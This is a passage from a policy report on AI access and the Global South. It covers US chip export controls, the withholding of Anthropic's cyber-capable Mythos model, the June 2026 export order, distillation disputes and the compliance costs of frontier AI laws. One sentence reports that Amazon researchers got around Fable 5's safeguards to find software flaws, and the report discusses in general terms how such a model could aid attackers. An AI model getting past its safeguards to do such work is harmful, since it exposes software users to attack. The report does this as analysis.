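No replacement had appeared by June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The old rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced. During that time, Chinese companies may have bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that someone in the supply chain put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, although the true figure is uncertain.

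### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The November rule took effect on 19 November and formally ended the diffusion rule, including its worldwide licensing and country caps. Sellers again need licences for countries on older US lists, which have covered China, Pakistan and the Gulf states, and now also for the five additional countries. BIS says it added the five because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there may end up with forbidden users.

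Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the new licences in the five countries, provided the seller reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials. BIS also threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements against governments that tolerate evasion. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

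The United States does not yet require sellers to track chips after export. A Senate bill would ask the Commerce Department to do so, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Chip exports to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and India do not need a licence on the basis of destination alone. Exports to the Democratic Republic of Congo do, because it has long been on the US arms-embargo list, along with Somalia, Sudan and Zimbabwe. A start-up in Kinshasa is therefore in the same legal category as a Chinese company. The US government drew up that list to stop weapons sales, and a country's place on it is little evidence of how dangerous its AI industry is.

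### Malaysia and Brazil

Malaysia first promised to comply and then bargained. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to follow the US rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. The government was preparing to help apply another country's rule while still seeking its details.

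On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on American companies but refused any that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the American condition as a requirement that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. The November rule mainly restricts chips going into Malaysia, so he may have been referring to separate trade terms. He said he accepted the condition because "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry.

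Five days later Anwar said talks were continuing and tens of thousands of workers could be affected. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he had raised the matter with Singapore and hoped the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, would take a common position. Three of the five newly listed countries besides Malaysia belong to ASEAN, so they could ask for the same exemption American companies have.

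Brazil's government was still assessing the rule's effects in mid-November, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) writes that the rule could delay a federal government supercomputer and private data centres that Brazil supports with tax incentives, but stresses that a licence requirement is not an embargo. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises BIS for never explaining why Brazil was on the list and suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. If so, BIS has imposed a licence requirement on a whole country because of one Chinese-linked project, even though recommender systems like TikTok's are exempt from the remote-access control.

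### The Gulf states, India and Pax Silica

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its security rules with those of the United States and prevent chips from being diverted, as part of a deal for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so each company could buy more computing power than the diffusion rule's basic allocation for a whole country. Rich governments can obtain such terms by promising investment and security guarantees, but a country like Zambia has much less to offer.

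India has objected to restrictions in principle, as it did at the Security Council in 2025, but it has also sought access. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, which the US State Department had launched two months earlier. Members sign a non-binding declaration on making supply chains more secure, from minerals and chips to data centres and AI models. The UAE and Qatar joined in January.

Membership in Pax Silica offers India investment and closer ties with the United States, whose chips Indian developers need. It also fits India's wish to depend less on China for minerals and electronics. But the declaration gives members no chip quota or licence exemption. BIS put Singapore on the November list even though it was a founding member. India is not on that list, but the rule does not link its absence to Pax Silica.

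In September, African leaders complained mostly about rule-making, minerals and infrastructure, as one would expect when their countries' companies can usually buy chips without a licence but struggle to pay for them. The G77's wording on "measures that restrict technology flows" gives these leaders' governments a common position against controls, but it does not mean that licences are a priority for each of them.

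### China's objection and the votes on peaceful uses

China objects to the controls on principle. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its law to dealings between other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries were defending Chinese companies, but the point about jurisdiction also applies to Malaysia, where a company may now need American permission to move a chip between two sites within the country.

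China had taken a similar argument to the UN General Assembly before the 2022 chip controls. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted China's resolution on promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology "in the context of international security". In it, the Assembly expressed concern about undue restrictions on exporting materials, equipment and technology to developing countries for peaceful purposes. It urged governments not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, and it acknowledged governments' duties to prevent the spread of weapons. The Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution from China in 2022.

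The 2021 vote was 78 in favour and 53 against, with 32 abstentions. Western countries were the core of the opposition and argued that existing export-control arrangements allow peaceful trade. The G77 has more than 130 members, so even if every vote in favour came from the group, over 50 of its members did not vote for the resolution. Some voted against it or abstained, and others were absent. Developing countries therefore gave the resolution substantial support but were not united behind it.

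Pakistan, one of the supporters, joined a Chinese statement on the subject in a 2023 UN disarmament debate and said that states should have access to peaceful technology "without any undue restrictions". It wanted governments to hold inclusive talks within the UN to agree rules for dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses. In the same speech, Pakistan warned that military AI could increase nuclear risks. It was therefore asking for a wider group to make the controls, much as Ishaq Dar did with pacing three years later.

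The resolutions are not binding and contain no test for when a restriction is "undue". The United States can vote against them and still argue that its chip controls comply with them, because an AI chip that trains a medical model can also train one for military hacking.

### How much of the compute gap do controls explain?

AI computing power is concentrated in the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research group, compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025. The United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for everyone else. These shares are rough, because the dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and Chinese owners may disclose less. Researchers at the University of Oxford also found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

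Export controls do not seem to be the main cause of the gap in computing power between countries. Germany, Japan and France could buy American chips freely, yet they share the remaining 10 percent of computing power with the rest of the world. China, the main target of the controls, ranks second. It bought many chips before the rules tightened and makes some of its own, but its position still shows that money, engineers and a large domestic industry matter more than easy access to licences.

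Costs explain much of the remaining gap in access to chips, and they would persist even if the United States abolished every export licence requirement. Ten thousand H100s at $30,000 each cost $300 million, before the cost of a data centre, and need roughly 15 megawatts of steady power. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. A company in Lagos also has to import servers in dollars, pay for backup generators and compete with foreign employers for engineers.

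Export controls probably slowed plans in the Gulf before the deals of 2025, even though money was available. The controls may now divert projects away from Malaysian and Brazilian owners. They can also deter investment in countries that need no licence today, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself and the Commerce Secretary could add its host country to the list in that time.

This makes the broadest version of the denial charge hard to defend. Gupta and Reddie argue that for the Global South, security through scarcity amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment" and forces countries there to rely on rich countries' software and infrastructure. That dependence is real, but in most poor countries it began well before the controls and has other causes. The charge fits Malaysia and Brazil better, and it fits China best, because the stated purpose of the rules is to keep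 advanced chips from Chinese companies.

### The defenders' case

Supporters of the controls have a good reason to focus on chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset in minutes, but advanced chips are physical goods that only a few factories make. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, which are hard to hide and easy to count. If a hostile military or a reckless developer gets those chips, governments can't reliably take them back by passing a rule later. As with restricted release, delaying such actors by even a year or two would help those defending against them, in the Global South as well as in the United States.

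Supporters of export controls can also point to suspected diversion of chips through Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and ABC News reports that Singapore had looked into possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia. Requiring licences for chip sales to such countries is a milder response than banning the sales.

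Gupta and Reddie doubt that controlling chips prevents the harm. They note that Chinese developers trained DeepSeek-R1, a leading model of early 2025, on chips that complied with the controls, and that Ukraine's army uses small models on modest hardware. These examples show that many military uses of AI need little compute, but controls may still work against the largest models, which need far more chips than a drone does.

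The exemption for American companies is the hardest part to defend. A Malaysian-owned data centre must wait for a licence that Google, operating nearby with similar customers, does not need. The difference has a security reason, because Washington can more easily inspect and punish an American parent company. But a Japanese or Indian company willing to open its records gets no exemption, and the rule gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in all five countries.

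BIS had already designed a less discriminatory approach. Its October 2024 programme allowed foreign data centres to qualify for advance approval if their governments gave assurances that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Offering this approval on equal terms to Malaysian and Brazilian operators, with audits of their customers, would address chip diversion without favouring American owners.

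## What happens when a model is withheld on safety grounds?

Chip controls mainly affect who can build frontier AI. A developer or a government can also withhold a finished model, even from countries that have plenty of chips. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and declined to release to the public. Banks and governments outside the United States spent months asking for access, and in June the US government barred foreigners from using its successor.

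### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking comes from its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

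Defenders and attackers use a tool like Mythos in almost the same way. Both look for a flaw and check that it is real, before defenders fix it or attackers use it to break in. Withholding Mythos gave the chosen defenders a head start but left everyone else waiting for access.

The head start was expected to be short. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

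How much an outsider suffers depends on the software it runs. A repair to Linux or a web browser reaches a bank in Nairobi as well as one in New York, and partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But nobody with access to Mythos is likely to check code that a Kenyan bank wrote for itself or bought from a local supplier. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was, so an institution that updates slowly may be in more danger after a repair comes out than before. Anthropic considers verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the bottleneck now, and access to Mythos only partly solves that.

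### Who got access, and when

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 goes to a few partners; Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, goes to the public |
| 12 June | The US government requires licences for foreign access; Anthropic switches both models off |
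| 26 June | More than 100 US institutions may use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide; foreign Mythos partners still wait |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |
| 3 November | Indian officials say their cybersecurity agency has Mythos |

The American launch partners of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access, made practical sense because much of the world runs their software. But in its announcement Anthropic also called the matter a security priority for democratic states and argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A reader in Islamabad could reasonably doubt that technical criteria alone would decide who got access next.

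Rich countries were also left out at first. *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* (PYMNTS) reports that officials and bankers outside the United States feared they would learn less about Mythos than their American counterparts. In mid-April an Anthropic executive promised the model to British financial institutions within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). But at the end of May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that British banks had still not worked out access (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, argued that every institution should be able to get the model, to keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse, according to Retail Banker International.

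The June expansion looked more like a division between North and South. Anthropic published no list of countries, but Panchbhai's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* cites one from the Financial Times that names India and thirteen rich countries, including Canada, France, Japan and South Korea.

Anthropic's selection criteria help to explain this. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is a sensible way to limit total damage, but it favours large countries and multinational suppliers. A payment system that all of Rwanda depends on serves only about 14 million people. Rwandan banks did gain some indirect protection, because SWIFT, which carries messages between the world's banks, was reportedly among the organisations admitted.

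### India's seven-month wait

Indian companies reacted within days of the launch. One97, which runs the Paytm payment app, and its competitors Razorpay and Pine Labs pressed Anthropic to let them test Mythos on their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, asked for Indian technology companies to be included in Glasswing, according to Vision IAS's *India Seeks Fair Mythos Access* (2026). Its members had a good argument, because many banks abroad also run Indian software. By late May, Infosys was preparing repairs to its widely used Finacle banking system, Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reports.

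India's government held talks with Washington and Anthropic, seeking equitable access to Mythos so that the country's critical infrastructure would not be compromised (Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*). It was asking to join the restricted group, and it accepted the case for restricting access.

India's own law was one obstacle. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main instant-payment network, wanted to test Mythos with a few banks. But Anthropic kept the model on tightly controlled servers in the United States, while the Reserve Bank of India has since 2018 required payment companies to store transaction data only in India, according to Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026). Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*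 reports that officials therefore pushed Anthropic to host its models in India.

Without waiting for access to Mythos, the Reserve Bank told banks and other firms it regulates to complete a board-approved assessment of their weaknesses by the end of June, with a plan for fixing them. Kawale and Panda (2026), in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30*, quote a payments executive whose industry was still waiting for Anthropic's approval. Most Indian firms had to use weaker models to prepare for Mythos-style attacks.

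Reports conflict on whether the Indian government itself has access to Mythos. Unnamed sources said in June that the few Indian organisations admitted to Glasswing included government agencies, according to Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. But on 13 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said access was still under negotiation, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Meanwhile, the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was running a "war room" with substitute models that offered an estimated 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capabilities, though it is unclear how anyone measured this.

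CERT-In had access to Mythos by early November. IT ministry officials promised to use it slowly, saying "the cure should not be worse than the problem" (Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*). CERT-In had only a month to prepare before the period in which Anthropic expected competitors to catch up, while JPMorganChase, a launch partner, had nearly eight months.

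South African banks faced the same problem. *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert* (McLeod, 2026) reports that Capitec, the country's largest retail bank by number of customers, had formally applied for access by 22 April and was in direct talks with Anthropic. MyBroadband reported a security executive's warning that exclusion could widen the gap between organisations that can test themselves against AI-assisted attacks and those that cannot. The reasoning is sound, although the executive's industry sells protection against such attacks.

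South Africa had another source of information through its seats on the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries and central banks. Anthropic was due to brief the board in May, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026). India is also a member, but most African countries are not. Malawi's central bank, for example, would have had no seat at the briefing and no domestic bank as prominent as Capitec to make its case.

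### What Washington ordered in June

The order of 12 June was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic alone. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available.

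The legal basis was novel. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to the whole world. The Commerce Department had advised for years that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the required public-notice process and whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained unrestricted.

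Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that denied foreigners access to the model after Amazon researchers reported that they had got around its safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that some, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If those tests were right, the order withheld help that foreigners could get by downloading a Chinese model.

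On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, but the company was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign partners. That probably explains why Krishnan described export restrictions as a hurdle two weeks after Washington formally lifted them.

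The US government kept some control over future releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for later models and to report malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

Semafor adds that the US government had worried about one Mythos partner's links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. If such links generally disqualify companies from access, many African phone companies could be excluded, because Huawei supplies much of their equipment.

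In response to the order, some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch", Sobhan reports. Within three days of the order, India was planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. An agency in a smaller country could also decide that it needs domestic infrastructure but have no money to build it.

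Access has since become easier. Security teams can now apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program without waiting for an invitation. A bank in Nairobi can therefore apply on its own initiative, although an American company still decides whether it qualifies. Mythos 5.2 also costs less than Mythos Preview, at $8 rather than $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model.

### Open-weight models as a way around

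Some users switched to Chinese models while Fable 5 was unavailable. According to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude work to DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that foreign banks also began looking for additional suppliers.

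For a developing country, an open-weight model avoids several of the problems India had with Mythos. The payments corporation could run one on Indian servers and keep customers' data in the country, and no foreign government could switch it off. The corporation would still need chips and skilled staff. It would also have no guarantee of getting the next version, because a Chinese developer can stop publishing its models, or Beijing can tell it to stop.

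Open-weight models also change the safety argument for withholding others. If CERT-In can do 60 or 70 percent of Mythos's work with substitutes that anyone can obtain, so can a criminal group. Restricting Mythos keeps only the remaining capability from attackers, while defenders need good tools more urgently. This favours giving defenders access sooner, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have published the model, because the remaining capability may include the most dangerous part, such as linking several small flaws into a complete takeover of a machine. The case for restriction will weaken as open models approach that level. Kutler and Weldon mention that one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, is already said to rival Fable 5.

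### The dispute over copied models

In September 2026 the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's parameters. Companies also distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones, so the technique is not improper in itself.

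Distillation matters for safety because a copy can acquire some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copy is open-weight, a capability that an American company meant to restrict could become available to anyone. Washington also has a commercial reason to object, since Chinese models compete with American ones for customers in India and Africa. Both concerns can be genuine, but they call for different rules. A safety rule would require tests of what the Chinese model can do, however its developer trained it, while a rule to protect American companies would penalise the copying even if the model were harmless.

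Restrictions aimed at Chinese developers could also affect their users. If Washington penalised companies for using the accused models, a start-up in Lagos could keep the parameters it had already downloaded, but might lose its American cloud provider or customers. Washington's 2025 warning about Huawei chips shows it is willing to expose foreign users of Chinese technology to legal risk.

American developers could also protect themselves by checking customers' identities more strictly and limiting heavy use. A university in Dhaka that sends a model thousands of questions for research might look much like a company trying to copy it, and could lose its account by mistake.

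Identity checks could make another order like June's more likely to last. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, and they had their own reasons to want it back. With reliable checks, a company could cut off only its foreign users, who cannot vote in US elections.

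## What does compliance cost, and who has to pay it?

Testing and reporting duties cost the developer first, whereas withholding a model hurts the people who cannot use it. When the G77 warns about barriers, it assumes that developers in poorer countries will be among those who pay. Hardly any of them do under the EU's AI Act and the new laws of California, New York and Illinois, because the heavier duties start at amounts of compute that few developers outside the United States and China have used. Most of the cost to developing countries comes indirectly, through exports to Europe and local copies of foreign laws.

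### Who the laws cover

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | General-purpose models, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data, representative in the EU | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission designates | The same, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same |
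| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework and risk assessments | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers register with the state | From January 2027 |
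| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | From January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

The EU's upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match the most advanced models or have a comparable impact. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also place models below that threshold in the upper tier, so an Indian laboratory that trained a very capable model with less compute could be covered too. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Pearce, of the law firm K&L Gates, notes that the EU postponed other parts of the Act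 in July 2026 but left the general-purpose duties on schedule.

The American states add a revenue test. California's legislators wanted to follow the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer that passes 10^26 operations but has annual revenue under $500 million mainly has to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its languages and intended uses. Only larger developers have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

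New York and Illinois can also charge large developers, but not smaller firms, for the regulator's own costs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides these costs among the large developers, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar power in Illinois.

The $500 million threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies. If Reliance, the Indian conglomerate, set up a subsidiary that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the subsidiary would count as large from the start. The relief for small companies would therefore do little for the developing-country developers most likely to train such models, because they are units of big groups.

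Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws reach effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because they apply when users in those states can access a model. New York exempts universities doing academic research, but only those in New York State. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California has no such exemption. On paper, New York's law therefore treats a university in Nairobi worse than one in Buffalo. The difference hardly matters at present, because renting enough chips for 10^26 operations would cost well over $100 million, more than almost any university can afford.

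### How to estimate a model's compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for the training compute of large language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards to correct the model takes roughly four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter.

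Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63 times the EU's lower threshold, 63 percent of its upper threshold, and about 6 percent of the American one.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023, with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 38 percent of the EU's upper threshold. The institute's earlier Falcon 40B, trained on a trillion tokens, comes to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just inside the lower tier.

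The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction, so their developers need to count operations another way. Under the guidelines, developers can also estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully they were used. Either estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so a small developer can work out its position without hiring an auditor.

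Some of the counting rules matter more than the formula. Compute used for evaluations does not count, so extra testing cannot push a model over the threshold. A developer that distills a larger model into a smaller one does not have to count the compute used to make the larger one. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These exclusions spare many small developers in Bengaluru or São Paulo from compliance, but they also leave the safety risks of distilled models uncovered.

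### Models from developing countries

Epoch AI tracks models above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold, and estimates that training one costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) sorts these models by the location of the main organisation behind them. Besides China, its list includes three rich members of the G77, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

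Training a model above 10^25 FLOP in a developing country other than China would be a much larger undertaking. The European Commission estimates that training at that level costs tens of millions of euros and says that a handful of companies make the models in its upper tier. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data up to August 2026 shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute behind frontier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that the data are incomplete because researchers choose which models to include. The data still make it unlikely, though not impossible, that an Indian or Gulf developer has already crossed 10^25 FLOP.

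An Indian laboratory could soon reach 10^25 operations of training compute. A model with 100 billion parameters, all used for every token, would reach that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Reaching the American threshold would take ten times as much compute, which would cost about $140 million in chip rental at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour.

### What the cost estimates say

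The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* is the most detailed estimate of what it would cost to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The think tank published it in December 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, so its figures are forecasts. They are based on a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other versions under negotiation.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
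|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The think tank assumed that, at the smallest size, a developer would need five extra staff for three months: three in operations and legal work, and two researchers who try to make the model misbehave. It used San Francisco salaries and lengthened the work by a third for each tenfold increase in compute. It estimated the cost of external evaluation by asking experts and looking at comparable industries, because academics and non-profits did most of the testing at the time and there was no real market price.

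The totals rise by only 72 percent while compute rises a hundredfold. Compliance on these figures is close to a fixed cost.

Some of the assumptions overstate the cost for a developer in a poorer country. The Future Society notes that San Francisco salaries are two to three times European ones, and it allowed for a second external evaluation after a failed first attempt. But testing has become more demanding since 2023. Five people working for four months put in roughly 3,300 hours on all the internal work, while Anthropic and its partners spent thousands of hours just trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

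The percentages are less reliable than the totals. The Future Society assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, based on half of what OpenAI spent in 2022, and buys its own chips. It assumed they buy chips because cloud companies often lacked clusters big enough for the largest models. A small developer could rent chips instead. Under the Commission's assumptions about speed and utilisation, 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 hours on a single H100 chip, or €1.1 million at an assumed rent of €2 an hour. If the developer spends another €3 million on staff, a compliance bill of €0.82 million equals 20 percent of those costs, rather than 1.34 percent.

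That company does not have to pay most of this bill, however, because the final Act requires evaluations only in the upper tier. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, documentation is the main duty with a published cost estimate. The Future Society quotes the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality-management system at about €330,000. Those figures are for high-risk AI products such as recruitment software, so they are only a rough guide to the costs for a language model. The lower tier does not require a quality-management system, and documentation for a model like Falcon 180B would probably cost tens of thousands of euros. The copyright policy, the summary of training data and the EU representative would add to that.

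Developers can avoid the documentation and representative duties by publishing a lower-tier model under a free and open-source licence. Falcon 180B would probably not qualify, because its licence requires separate permission to offer the model as a hosted service, and the Commission's guidelines disqualify licences that require separate commercial terms for particular uses. A developer in the Gulf can therefore lower its European costs by changing its licence, but it would give up some control over how others earn money from the model.

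### Audits and evaluations

Nobody has yet paid for an audit under the Illinois law, since the requirement starts in 2028. The price will depend heavily on what the auditor has to examine. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act, including the developer's internal controls. This resembles ordinary corporate auditing, but the auditor must also have expertise in frontier model safety.

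*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes more ambitious audits, in which outsiders evaluate the developer's systems and verify its safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The developer would have to pay the auditor and provide secure facilities and staff time. How much access, data and compute an audit needs is still a research question, as the title of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) indicates. The closest figure to a price is The Future Society's forecast of €101,000 to €410,000 per model for external evaluation.

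The cost of automated tests is better documented. In 2025 a Princeton-led team ran nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, making more than 21,000 attempts, for about $40,000. A well-funded start-up or a public institute in Nairobi could afford that. Tests for biological or cyber risks cost more because they need specialists to design realistic tasks, get the best performance out of the model and judge whether an answer would help an attacker.

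None of these figures comes from a developing country. The Future Society used American salaries, the Commission's assessment concerned Europe, and the Illinois audits have not begun. The estimates cannot show whether a company in Nairobi would save money on local staff or spend more by flying in foreign evaluators.

### The same bill for a large and a small developer

Suppose that three companies each train a model of 10^25 FLOP and pay The Future Society's estimate of €0.98 million. The revenues are illustrative.

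| Developer | Yearly revenue | Bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | €10 billion | 0.01% |
| Medium-sized developer | €500 million | 0.2% |
| Start-up | €10 million | 9.8% |

The start-up's burden is a thousand times heavier than the large laboratory's. If the start-up released two such models a year, it would pay for most of the evaluation work twice, although it could reuse its quality-management system.

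But a start-up with €10 million in revenue cannot train this model from its own income. If training costs €30 million, its investors have already put up the equivalent of three years' revenue, and compliance adds about 3 percent to the training bill. A fixed cost of this size could matter to a company running out of money, but it would rarely decide whether anyone attempts a model on this scale.

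The large laboratory could pass its costs on to customers in developing countries, but the amount would be tiny. If it recovered even the €1.41 million estimated for a 10^26 model by raising prices across €10 billion of sales, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by less than a third of a cent. Delay could hurt customers more. A hospital that waits two months for a better diagnostic tool goes without its benefits during that time, and this loss does not appear in the developer's accounts.

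### Firms that adapt someone else's model

Most AI companies in developing countries build on existing models, and the EU rules mostly don't apply to them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

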